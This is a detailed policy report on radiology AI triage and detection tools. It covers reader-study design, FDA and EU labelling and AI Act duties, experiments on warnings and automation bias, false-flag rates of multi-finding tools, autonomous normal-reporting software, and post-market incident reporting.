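The earlier estimate was that detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of other findings that readers report would take 1,090 readings with the tool and 1,090 without. With 24 readers, that would mean 46 X-rays if each reading were independent. But readings of the same X-ray are not independent, because some tumours are so faint that almost everyone misses them. If the correlation between readers' results on the same X-ray is 0.05, the study needs 1 + (23 × 0.05) = 2.15 times as many readings, or about 98 X-rays, which is why the two groups with another important finding have 100 X-rays each. The true correlation could be higher, so a small pilot study would be sensible.

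The full study would involve 400 X-rays and 19,200 readings, somewhat more than Bettinger and colleagues needed. At one minute per reading, that is 320 hours, or about 13 hours per reader. Someone would also have to establish what each X-ray shows. A company already planning a reader study could add just the first group, which would require 100 extra X-rays and 80 extra hours.

The X-rays with two conditions would be the hardest to find. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax and 15% of those also have another important finding, a hospital would have to search about 33,000 X-rays to find 100 of them. It would need to search only about 735 to find 100 that had another important finding but no flag. A company with a limited budget should therefore start with the unflagged group, which also includes more patients.

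A study of this size could still miss a harmful effect. A fall of 2.5 points would cancel the tool's benefit in the earlier example, and detecting it would take about 380 X-rays in the unflagged group instead of 100. The readers would also see far more disease than in ordinary work, so they might search more carefully. A finding of no difference would rule out a large effect under test conditions, but it wouldn't prove that the tool is harmless in a busy emergency department.

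The FDA or a professional body could reduce the cost of such studies by collecting one set of X-rays, especially the rare ones that show two conditions, for several companies to use. The set would have to stay confidential, so that companies couldn't train their software on it and readers couldn't learn which findings to look for.

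## Whether labels, warnings and screen design prevent misreading

Telling clinicians more clearly what it means when a tool marks nothing would cost much less than a reader study. US and EU law already require manufacturers to describe their tools' limits, but mostly in documents that clinicians don't have to open before reading a scan. The few experiments on warnings suggest that they are better at preventing errors from false marks than from missing ones.

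### US labelling rules

Under US law, a device's labelling includes the label, the instructions and other accompanying written material, and none of it may be false or misleading. Imaging AI is generally a prescription device, so Part 801 of the federal device regulations requires its labelling to tell licensed practitioners how to use it safely, including its indications, hazards and precautions.

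The special controls for triage tools, in 21 CFR 892.2080, require the labelling to describe the intended patients and users, the training users need, the compatible scanners and the results of the accuracy tests. The labelling must also cover limitations, including situations in which the device may fail or perform below its expected level. The regulation gives poor image quality as an example.

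That requirement works better for false negatives than for out-of-scope findings. A pneumothorax tool that doesn't flag a tumour is performing as expected, so a manufacturer could comply without mentioning tumours. The indications name the conditions the tool looks for, and the clinician has to infer which ones it doesn't. The regulation also doesn't require any of this to appear on the reading screen. Part 801 requires standalone software to display its unique device identifier at startup or through a menu command, but the triage rule has no similar requirement for the list of conditions.

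In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that the labelling state that the device uses AI and describe the model's inputs and outputs, how the company tested it, and its known limitations. FDA guidance doesn't bind companies even in final form, although a company that departs from it can expect questions from reviewers.

### What EU law requires

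Annex I of the MDR requires a device's instructions for use to state its intended purpose, indications, target patients and intended users. The instructions must also cover the device's performance, any remaining risks, any special training users need, and "limitations of use". That phrase is broader than the US wording and could easily cover the fact that a pneumothorax tool doesn't assess the rest of the chest.

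The same annex requires a manufacturer to first try to remove a risk through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on safety information and, where appropriate, training. A company that recognises false reassurance as a hazard should therefore rely on a sentence in the manual only as a last resort. But a notified body can hardly insist on a safer display when there is so little evidence about which displays are safer.

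The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. AI medical devices are high-risk if a notified body must assess them, which is the case for imaging tools in class IIa and above.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | In force for imaging AI in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR, Annex I | Manufacturer | Instructions that cover purpose, performance, risks and limitations | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Manufacturer and hospital | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Yes |
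| AI Act, Article 13 | Manufacturer | Instructions that help users interpret the output, and that cover risks from foreseeable misuse | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | A design that people can oversee effectively | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Use in line with the instructions, and oversight by competent, trained people | No |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act could help with out-of-scope findings, because treating a blank result as an all-clear for the whole image is a foreseeable misuse. Article 14 explicitly covers automation bias, requiring that the people who oversee a system be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output. But the manufacturer doesn't have to show that this awareness changes how they read images, so a company might try to comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to its training slides.

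Article 26 would matter most for triage alerts that go to physicians outside radiology. A hospital would have to consider whether an emergency physician who receives these alerts is competent to oversee the tool.

### When the AI Act's duties will apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date when Articles 13, 14 and 26 start to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

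The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore don't yet have a finished set of standards for meeting Article 14.

Many existing tools may remain exempt from the duties after August 2028. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A pneumothorax tool launched in 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years. Adding new findings would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption might discourage companies from broadening their tools.

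The omnibus also lets the Commission limit some duties where the MDR already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The limits can apply to Articles 13 and 14 but not to Article 26, so they could reduce manufacturers' duties but not hospitals'.

Medical devices could still leave this part of the AI Act. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to amend the MDR would move them to another section of the Act's list of product laws. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* that products in that section are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless a later Commission act applies them. Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. But on 7 May, Parliament and the member states agreed in the omnibus talks to keep medical devices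 fully within the Act, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences* by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

That agreement didn't end the dispute, because the MDR reform is a separate bill. In September, the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that medical devices could still leave the AI Act through that reform. The TÜV-Verband raised the risk of exemptions again on 3 December, when Parliament's health committee voted on the bill. The duties are legally set to apply from August 2028 for now, but they may never apply in their present form to medical devices.

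Article 4 of the EU's AI Act already applies, but the omnibus weakened it. Manufacturers and hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, and the European Union states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A short course on what a pneumothorax tool checks would probably meet the new requirement.

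### From the regulatory file to the worklist

Annalise's triage tool for brain CT, cleared in April 2023, shows how a warning can fail to reach users. According to the indications form in the FDA's published file, the tool's results are not intended "to rule out specific findings" and must not "preclude clinical assessment" of the scan.

The first of these warnings covers false negatives, so a clinician who follows it will still look for bleeding on an unflagged scan. The warning doesn't mention tumours or any other condition the tool doesn't check. The second covers the rest of the scan, but in language that few clinicians would connect with a missed tumour. The indications for Annalise's spinal fracture tool were clearer because they excluded anomalies other than the fracture.

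Under the triage rule, the instructions for use must describe the tool's limitations and accuracy. The people who choose and install the software probably read them, but a doctor who joins the night shift two years later may not. Harrison.ai offered to put an electronic copy in the user interface, which would at least make the instructions easy for that doctor to find.

Annalise's software sends a result for the whole scan to the hospital's image or order management system. The result is a notification or a priority, and the FDA's summary describes no warning alongside it. If the software finds nothing, there is no notification to attach a warning to. The hospital's system may come from another company, so the manufacturer may have little control over how the worklist displays the result on the reading screen.

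The worklist also omits useful accuracy figures. At the same threshold, the tool detected 91.4% of subdural and epidural bleeds (bleeding between the brain and the skull) on thin-slice scans, but only 82.4% on scans with thicker slices. A clinician should therefore put less trust in the absence of a flag on a thick-slice scan, but unflagged scans of both types look the same on the worklist.

### Three experiments on warnings

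In three experiments published in 2023, researchers at the University of Warwick tested whether warnings reduce over-reliance on detection software. Each experiment had 40 participants from the university's paid volunteer pool. Their average age was between 18 and 25 in each experiment, and none had training in reading mammograms.

The researchers pasted images of cancers onto normal mammograms and taught the participants to recognise the cancers. A red box simulated the software's output. On mammograms with a cancer, the box marked the cancer 60% of the time and the wrong place 20% of the time. The other 20% had no box. A quarter of the mammograms without a cancer also had a box.

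In the first experiment, which also included harmless lumps, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The second experiment used much stronger messages. One group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them, while the other read that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. The third experiment repeated these messages but reduced the share of mammograms with a cancer from 50% to 10%.

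| Experiment | Misses when the box was in the wrong place | Misses when there was no box | False alarms when there was a false box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mild warning | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 2: strong warning | Fewer with the warning | No clear difference | Fewer with the warning |
| 3: strong warning, fewer cancers | No clear difference | No clear difference | Fewer with the warning |

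The strong warning made participants less likely to follow a false box, and it didn't make them miss more of the cancers that the box marked correctly. The researchers reasonably describe this as a reduction in over-reliance. But the warning made no clear difference in any of the experiments when a cancer had no box, which is the closest equivalent to a tool not flagging a finding. The reduction in misses in the second experiment came from images where a box was in the wrong place.

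Even that reduction is uncertain. It was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared in the third experiment, where cancers were rarer but, at 10%, still far more common than in real screening. The experiments also had no group without a message, so some of the difference may have come from encouraging one group to use the boxes rather than from warning the other.

The participants weren't much like clinicians. In the second experiment, they averaged less than two seconds per mammogram. Radiologists know far more about what can go wrong in an image, and they may respond differently to a warning. But the warning in the experiment, which participants saw just before they started, told them to ignore the software. That is much more forceful than anything a manufacturer could use, because a hospital wouldn't buy software it wanted its staff to ignore.

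The indications for a real tool are more like the mild warning, and clinicians may have read them months earlier. Showing the warning on every unflagged scan would remind clinicians of it, but the repetition would make it easier to ignore. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, it would appear 891 times.

### Outlining the suspicious area and deleting AI results

In the lung cancer experiment described earlier, Bernstein and colleagues also tested two changes that don't depend on a warning. In one session, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the supposed AI called an X-ray "Abnormal". In another, the researchers told radiologists that the AI results would not be saved in the patient's file.

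| What radiologists saw or heard | Missed cancers labelled "Normal" | Unnecessary CT requests on X-rays falsely labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed significantly fewer of the falsely "Normal" cancers in the session with boxes than in the equivalent session without them. This is surprising because the boxes appeared only on other X-rays. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the "Abnormal" images and left radiologists with more attention for the rest.

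That explanation is plausible, but the session with boxes always came last. By then, the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time and may have remembered some or grown more sceptical of the AI. The sessions were almost four months apart on average, which makes remembering less likely but doesn't rule it out. With five radiologists and four such cancers, the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three fewer misses.

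The evidence for deleting the results is weaker still. There was about one fewer miss, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Unnecessary CT requests did fall significantly, from 86.0% to 80.5%. The researchers think radiologists disagree with AI less readily when a record of the disagreement exists. This fits the mock-jury experiments, in which participants judged radiologists more harshly for rejecting a correct flag. The radiologists in this study knew a mistake couldn't lead to a lawsuit, so the effect could be larger in practice.

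Deletion would be a poor rule even if it helped. A hospital that deletes AI results can't later check which missed cancers the software failed to flag, and a harmed patient loses part of the evidence. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, hospitals will also have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A hospital could instead reduce the pressure on radiologists by, for example, keeping the AI result in a separate audit record rather than in the patient's report.

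If regulators required outlines, US triage companies would need evidence that their tools help readers. That evidence would be useful, but two or three fewer misses in a small experiment don't justify making every triage company produce an outline.

### Reading first and training

A warning works only if readers can resist the influence of the AI result, whereas withholding the result until they have searched the image keeps it from influencing that search. In an earlier experiment by the Warwick group, untrained participants missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the boxes were there from the start.

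The evidence from radiologists is less encouraging. In the Italian mammography experiment, wrong AI results misled them almost as often when they had read the image before seeing the AI result as when they had not.

Reading first could still work better for out-of-scope findings. The Italian radiologists changed their minds about the condition the AI had assessed. If a radiologist has already written down a broken rib, a blank result from a pneumothorax tool gives no reason to delete it, and it can't cut short a search that is already finished. This argument depends on a careful first reading, and radiologists might read less carefully if they know the AI will check the image afterwards.

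Requiring radiologists to finish their own reading first would also erase some or all of the small time saving on unflagged X-rays in the South Korean study. With triage tools, radiologists can't strictly read first, because the tool has to reorder the worklist before anyone opens the scans. A hospital could hide which scans the tool had flagged, but radiologists would soon guess why a scan was at the top.

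Training is the remaining option, and US and EU rules both treat it as part of safe use. General skill is not enough, since wrong AI results misled even experienced readers in the Nottingham study and in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Training on a particular tool could help more than a general course on automation bias. For a tool that detects only pneumothorax, clinicians could practise on unflagged X-rays, some with a pneumothorax the tool had missed and others with a tumour or a broken rib, and then see what they had overlooked. This would show them the difference between a false negative and an out-of-scope finding, which a warning can only describe. The idea is reasonable but unproven, and the effect could fade after months of ordinary work in which unflagged X-rays almost never show a pneumothorax.

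### Which changes are worth requiring

Regulators have good reason to require a short statement of scope on the reading screen, even though it may not reduce missed findings. Clinicians, especially physicians outside radiology, can't tell what the absence of an alert means unless they know which conditions the tool checks for. The statement would be easy to add, wouldn't change the tool's accuracy and would use information the manufacturer already has to provide. To limit repetition, the screen could show it when a clinician opens the worklist and make it available with one click from each scan.

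The wording should state separately that the software can miss the finding it looks for and that it does not look for others. "Not intended to rule out specific findings" could become "An unflagged scan may still show a pneumothorax. The software has not checked for anything else." A manufacturer could then test the new wording by asking clinicians, after a session with the tool, what an unflagged scan means. If 20% of users misunderstood the wording, a test with 15 clinicians would have a 96% chance of including at least one who did.

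Showing that the statement prevents missed findings would be much harder. Suppose a tool lowers readers' detection of other findings from 80% to 75%, and the statement restores half of the loss. Under the same assumptions as the earlier reader study, a company with 24 readers would need about 400 X-rays to detect the improvement. That is too much to require of a company to test a single sentence, but a regulator or professional body could fund one such study for a whole group of tools.

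Hospitals that use detection tools should consider having clinicians read the image before seeing the tool's output, particularly if the clinicians are inexperienced or the tool covers few conditions. The evidence is too mixed for regulators to require this.

Regulators should not accept a warning as proof that a company has dealt with false reassurance. In the Warwick experiments, when the software drew no box, even an instruction to ignore it did not clearly reduce misses. A company that lists this hazard in its risk file should have to show how clinicians read unflagged images, whatever its label contains.

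## Whether tools that cover more findings reduce the risk

In January 2026 the FDA cleared a triage tool from Aidoc that checks CT scans of the abdomen for 11 urgent conditions. Aidoc sells it with three checks that the FDA had cleared earlier, making 14 in all. The tool leaves fewer conditions unchecked than a single-finding tool, but it may produce more false flags, and clinicians may find the absence of a flag more reassuring.

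### What Aidoc's abdominal CT tool covers

Aidoc's *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* lists all 14 conditions.

| Part of the body | What the tool checks for | Examples of what it does not check for |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel | Appendicitis; diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall); small bowel obstruction; large bowel obstruction; poor blood supply to the bowel or gas in its wall | Bowel cancer |
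| Abdominal cavity | Abscess; free gas | Cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen |
| Organs | Spleen injury; liver injury; kidney injury; kidney stones that block the flow of urine | Acute pancreatitis; acute cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder); tumours |
| Blood vessels | Aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the aorta); large aortic aneurysm | Clots in the veins of the liver |
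| Bones | Pelvic fracture | Spinal fracture |

These gaps matter because pancreatitis and cholecystitis are common causes of severe abdominal pain. A competing tool from the US company a2z Radiology AI checks for both, according to Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, but it covers only seven conditions, and neither tool checks for cancer.

Aidoc calls its tool "comprehensive" and describes it as a safety net for busy emergency departments. A doctor who knows only the marketing could easily assume that it covers pancreatitis. The statement of use in the FDA's published file does little to prevent this. It makes "notified clinicians" responsible for viewing the full images, but doesn't mention clinicians who receive no notification. It also has no warning against using the tool to rule out findings, although Annalise included one for its brain CT tool.

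The predicate was Aidoc's single-finding tool for aortic dissection. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the review took 112 days and the clearance has no predetermined change control plan. The a2z tool has such a plan, but it covers only the seven conditions already cleared, so neither company could use one to add a new disease.

Aidoc tested each of the 11 new checks on 280 scans, about half of which showed the condition. The company used 1,769 different scans from six US sites, so some appeared in more than one test. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injury, and specificity from 95.7% for abscess to 99.3% for large bowel obstruction and kidney injury. These good results suggest that a company can broaden a tool without making its individual checks less accurate.

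Medicare has also started to reward tools that cover more findings. The American College of Radiology reports that it will pay hospitals up to $137.53 extra per case for Aidoc's tool in fiscal year 2027, though that is less than the maximum for Harrison.ai's single-finding hydrocephalus software.

### How false flags add up

A specificity of 98% means that a check falsely flags 2% of the scans without its target condition. If a tool makes n checks, each with specificity s, and their errors are independent, the share of normal scans with at least one false flag is

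P = 1 − sⁿ

| Specificity of each check | 1 check | 14 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 25% | 87% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% | 4% | 26% |

Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026), which carries Aidoc's announcement, gives an average sensitivity of 97% and an average specificity of 98%, with top figures of 98.5% and 99.7%. No single check in the FDA's table has a specificity of 99.7% at the default setting. But the tool has five settings, and the top figures match the average sensitivity at one extreme setting and the average specificity at the other.

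| Setting | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity | Scans free of all 11 conditions that get a false flag, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3.5% |

A hospital can therefore have very few false flags, but the tool will then miss about 8% of the conditions it looks for instead of 3%. Aidoc also says the tool produces roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition products, but the FDA's summary contains no such comparison. Aidoc's own check for free gas, which the FDA cleared in an updated form in November 2025, had a specificity of 94.6% (Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*), or a false-flag rate of 5.4%. The 11 new checks average 2.4% at the default setting, which is less than half that rate but well over a tenth of it.

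In practice, errors aren't independent. If a patient moves during the scan or has a metal hip that causes streaks across the image, several checks can go wrong at once. Inflammation near the bowel might look like appendicitis, diverticulitis and an abscess. Aidoc also built the 11 checks on one foundation model, so they may share its weaknesses. When errors overlap, more of the false flags fall on the same scans, so fewer scans receive any.

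If the false-flag rates in Aidoc's test hold for ordinary scans, the share of scans with at least one false flag is between 4.3% (the rate for abscess, the worst check) and 26.6% (all 11 rates added together), depending on how much the false flags overlap. The estimate of 24% is near the top of that range. The rates could also be lower for healthy patients, because the test's negative scans included scans from people with cancer, injuries and chronic disease, any of which might trigger a false flag.

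The number of checks matters less than their accuracy. By the same arithmetic, the a2z tool would falsely flag about 29% of scans free of its seven conditions, compared with 24% for Aidoc's tool with 11, mainly because a2z's check for free air has a specificity of only 88.6%. False flags also add up when several products are run on the same scan. Based on the accuracy figures in the FDA's file, running Aidoc's four-condition CT tool alongside the 11 checks would raise the estimated share of scans falsely flagged from 24% to 32%.

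Suppose that 100 of 1,000 abdominal scans show one of the 11 conditions. At the default setting, Aidoc's tool would flag about 97 of these and 213 of the other 900, so two in three flagged scans would show none of the conditions. At the most specific setting, it would flag 92 of the 100 and 31 of the others. In the earlier queueing example, with one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, the default setting would make unflagged patients wait about 13 minutes longer than they would without the tool, and the most specific setting about 4 minutes longer. A patient with pancreatitis, which is not one of the 11 conditions, would also wait longer unless the tool flagged the scan by mistake.

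Americans have more than 20 million CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*. If every hospital used a triage tool like this, wrongly flagging 1% of scans would move about 200,000 a year up the reading list.

Companies could measure the rate directly. If Aidoc ran all its checks on 500 ordinary scans and had radiologists review the flagged ones, it could measure a rate of 24% to within about four percentage points. Neither company's FDA summary reports this rate. a2z did test all seven of its checks on the same 675 scans, but those scans contained 636 instances of the seven conditions, so perhaps few scans were free of all seven. The FDA could reasonably require this test for every multi-finding triage tool, since it costs little and hospitals need the rate to choose a setting.

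### Reader studies of multi-finding tools

*Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful reader study of a broad tool. It examines Chest-CAD, the detection tool described earlier, and the research team included staff of the tool's developer, Imagen Technologies. Chest-CAD draws boxes around suspicious areas of a chest X-ray and assigns each box to one of eight categories: heart, middle of the chest, lungs, pleura (the lining of the lungs), bones, soft tissue, hardware and other. The developer intended these categories to include every possible abnormality, so in principle no abnormality on the image is out of scope.

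The readers were six radiologists and 18 emergency, family and internal medicine physicians.

| | Without Chest-CAD | With Chest-CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all readers | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| Specificity, all readers | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Median reading time, radiologists | 69.5 seconds | 67.5 seconds |
| Median reading time, other physicians | 107 seconds | 98.5 seconds |

Radiologists missed 30% fewer abnormalities with Chest-CAD, and the other physicians missed 45% fewer. This is the strongest evidence that a broad tool can help readers with the whole image. It also suggests that readers can cope with false marks, because their specificity rose when they used the tool. On its own, Chest-CAD had a specificity of 88.7% across the categories, so it would put at least one false box on about 62% of normal X-rays if its errors were independent.

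The averages don't show how often readers found the abnormalities that the tool missed. In its standalone test on other X-rays, Chest-CAD found 90.8% of abnormalities. If it did equally well on the images in Anderson and colleagues' reader study, the readers' sensitivity of 85.6% with the tool could mean that they found 87% of the abnormalities it had marked and 76% of those it had missed, the same share as without the tool. It could also mean that they found 94% of the marked abnormalities and none of the others.

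The boxes are also broad. One labelled "Lungs" could mean pneumonia, scarring or a tumour, and the physician still has to work out which. DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool similarly uses four categories: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in the middle of the chest and abnormalities of the pleural space (Imaging Technology News). None covers bones, so a broken rib is out of scope. Broad categories make wide coverage easier in the US, but they can hide poor results for a rare disease within a category. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger samples to judge less common conditions.

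Ahn's study of a four-finding tool also found that detection of all four improved. But neither study compared a broad tool with a narrow one, and no one seems to have published such a comparison, though it would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could take software that recognises 14 conditions, show some readers all of its results and others only the results for appendicitis, and count how often each group missed pancreatitis.

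### Wider coverage against greater reassurance

Harrison.ai argues that broad approval would leave fewer findings unreported. Suppose that in the same 1,000 abdominal scans, 20 of the 100 patients with one of the 11 new conditions have appendicitis. Another 20 patients have one of the three conditions that Aidoc's earlier checks cover, and 80 have something else important, such as pancreatitis or cancer. A tool for appendicitis alone would leave about 180 of the 200 important findings unreported, while the 14-condition tool would leave about 84.

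If radiologists overlook 5% of the unreported findings with the narrow tool, they miss nine. With the broad tool, they would have to overlook about 11% to miss as many. The benefit therefore disappears if the broad tool roughly doubles the rate at which radiologists overlook findings it hasn't reported.

In the Nottingham study, the typical reader missed 29% of the cancers in question without AI and 61% with it, so the miss rate could double. The reanalysis of older mammography software found a much smaller change, of 4.7 percentage points. Both studies compared AI with no AI. Switching from a narrow tool to a broad one probably changes the miss rate less, because the narrow tool already reassures readers to some extent. A broader tool probably reduces the total number of missed findings, but the margin is too small for regulators to assume this.

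The total also doesn't show that the 80 patients with pancreatitis, cancer or another unlisted condition gain almost nothing from the wider coverage. If radiologists overlook 11% of these patients' findings instead of 5%, about nine of the 80 have a missed finding instead of four. A company could show an overall improvement even if its tool made radiologists worse at finding everything outside its list.

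Manufacturers can reassure radiologists further by replacing a blank result with an explicit message. In a brochure, Lunit (2025) advertises "normal flagging" and an automatic normal report "for quick and confident reading of normal cases". The US statement of use for a chest X-ray triage tool, reproduced in Innolitics' *Radify Triage*, however, specifies that the device "does not flag the condition as being absent". The Brown University experiment suggests that this difference matters, since radiologists missed far more cancers when the supposed AI had labelled an X-ray "Normal".

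### Software that reports an image as normal

Some European products go further and report normal images without any radiologist reading them. In 2022, Oxipit obtained a class IIb CE mark for ChestLink, which does this for chest X-rays. According to the device's entry on beudamed, an unofficial copy of the EU device database, ChestLink writes the reports for X-rays it classifies with confidence as having no "actionable radiological findings" and sends all others to a radiologist.

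A pneumothorax tool makes no error when it doesn't flag a tumour, but ChestLink does if it reports an X-ray with an actionable tumour as normal, whatever the type of tumour. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for the whole image, which matches the claim to the risk more closely. But ChestLink also removes the radiologist who might have noticed the tumour.

ChestLink still relies on a limited list of findings. Oxipit based it on software that recognises 75 findings, which make up about 90% of the abnormalities radiologists see each day, according to DOTmed. A rare abnormality outside the list might lower the software's confidence that an X-ray is normal, but this is not guaranteed.

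Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes how the company introduces its software at each hospital in three stages. Oxipit first runs the software on past X-rays to see which ones it could safely report. Oxipit's staff and the hospital's radiologists then check its reports on new patients. The software reports alone only after these checks. Oxipit says the software had a sensitivity of 99% and made no clinically relevant errors in its pilot hospitals, where it processed more than 500,000 X-rays.

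A British audit was less flattering. Sonam Vadera, a medical student at University Hospital Birmingham, and colleagues compared ChestLink's results with clinicians' reports on 82,761 chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives the results:

- Clinicians had reported 37,048 of the X-rays as normal, and ChestLink was confident enough to report 9,821 of these (26.5%). That is about 12% of all the X-rays.
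- In 426 cases (4.3%), ChestLink classed an X-ray as normal although the clinician had reported an abnormality.
- Fifteen of those disagreements (0.15%) were clinically significant.

At that rate, a hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year would send out about 18 normal reports a year for patients with a significant abnormality. Radiologists make such mistakes too, at a confirmed rate of one in 717 X-rays (0.14%) in the Dutch study by Topff and colleagues. But that rate covers all kinds of X-ray, whereas ChestLink reports only those it classifies as clearly normal, on which radiologists should make fewer mistakes. The audit also treated the clinicians' reports as correct, so it couldn't count abnormalities that both the clinician and the software missed.

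Breast screening is a simpler case, because the programme screens for one disease. On 2 September 2026, the German company Vara (2026) announced a class IIb certificate for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers organised screening only, and any use depends on national guidelines. The software is close to a single-finding tool whose negative result is the final report. This is reasonable as long as nobody expects the mammogram to reveal anything except breast cancer.

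Vara's public evidence is weaker than its announcement suggests. The company cites its large German study, in which radiologists with AI support detected more cancers. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that this study tested AI-supported double reading, not reporting by AI alone, and that radiologists chose when to use the software. Vara's announcement gives neither the share of mammograms the software would report alone nor the number of cancers among them. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save a lot of work while missing few cancers, but a screening programme would need both figures to judge this.

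ChestLink and Vara's software are in class IIb, the same class as Harrison.ai's European tool that helps a radiologist interpret an image. Manufacturers don't have to publish a summary of clinical performance for software in this class, even if it replaces a human reader. Regulators should require this summary for any device that can close a case on its own.

The United States has a precedent for such software outside radiology. In 2018, according to The Next Web, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for eye damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting the result. The problem of out-of-scope findings is most acute here, because if the photograph also shows signs of another eye disease and no clinician looks at it, the patient depends entirely on a later eye examination to detect that disease.

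### Software that drafts the whole report

The broadest tools write a draft report for a radiologist to edit. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported in June that Aidoc had received the designation for software that drafts chest X-ray reports. Harrison.ai announced one for its own report-drafting software in November. The designation gives a company faster review and more contact with the FDA, but it is not a clearance, and both products remain investigational. Harrison.ai says that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation, although the rest include recent ones that the FDA may still authorise.

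A tool that drafts reports writes sentences such as "no pleural effusion" and "the bones are normal" where a flagging tool would show nothing. Each sentence is a claim about the patient that a developer would have to test like any other. Radiologists may also find a written sentence harder to question than a missing flag on a worklist.

The time savings raise the same concern. In a pilot study described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, draft reports cut reporting time by 49%. a2z reported a saving of 17.8% for abdominal CT (AuntMinnie's *A2z raises $4.5M in seed round for CT triage system*). Some of the saving comes from less dictation, which is harmless. But if some comes from radiologists spending less time looking at the image, they will miss more of what the draft leaves out.

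Harrison.ai's figure cited earlier, that its drafts included 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed, allows a rough estimate of how many abnormalities drafts can omit before radiologists miss more with them than without them. Suppose that radiologists working alone find 900 of 1,000 abnormalities. If they accept every correct addition, the drafts help them find 63 of the other 100. Now suppose that detection of anything the drafts omit falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for the missed cancers in Nottingham. The losses outweigh the gain if the drafts omit more than about 197 of the 900 abnormalities that radiologists would have found alone, or 22%. Harrison.ai didn't report how many they omit in its announcement.

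## Whether monitoring after approval can find these misses

Few pre-approval studies measure whether clinicians miss out-of-scope findings, so regulators might hope to find these misses through post-market surveillance, the collection and review of evidence about a device after it goes on sale. Both the US and EU systems rely heavily on reports of individual incidents.

In a hypothetical case, a man goes to an emergency department with chest pain. A pneumothorax tool correctly leaves his chest X-ray unflagged, and the radiologist, reading quickly, overlooks a small lung tumour. Fourteen months later, a CT scan shows that the cancer has spread.

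### Whether US law requires a report

*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), part 803 of the device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, specifies who must report and when. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Clinicians can voluntarily report use errors through the FDA's MedWatch programme.

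The man's cancer would probably count as a serious injury, since the definition includes life-threatening illness. It is harder to say whether the tool contributed to that injury.

The tool didn't malfunction. A malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the manufacturer never intended this tool to find tumours. Intended performance depends on the use for which the manufacturer labels or markets the device. If the manufacturer had advertised the tool as a backup check for the whole chest X-ray, the FDA could argue that failing to flag a tumour was a malfunction.

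However, a death or serious injury can be reportable without a malfunction. Under Part 803, a device can also contribute to an injury through its labelling or through user error. The FDA's guidance *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) describes user error as a device-related mistake by the user, often reflecting problems with the labelling or user interface. A radiologist who searched less carefully because no flag appeared arguably made such a mistake, so the miss could be reportable even though the software worked as labelled.

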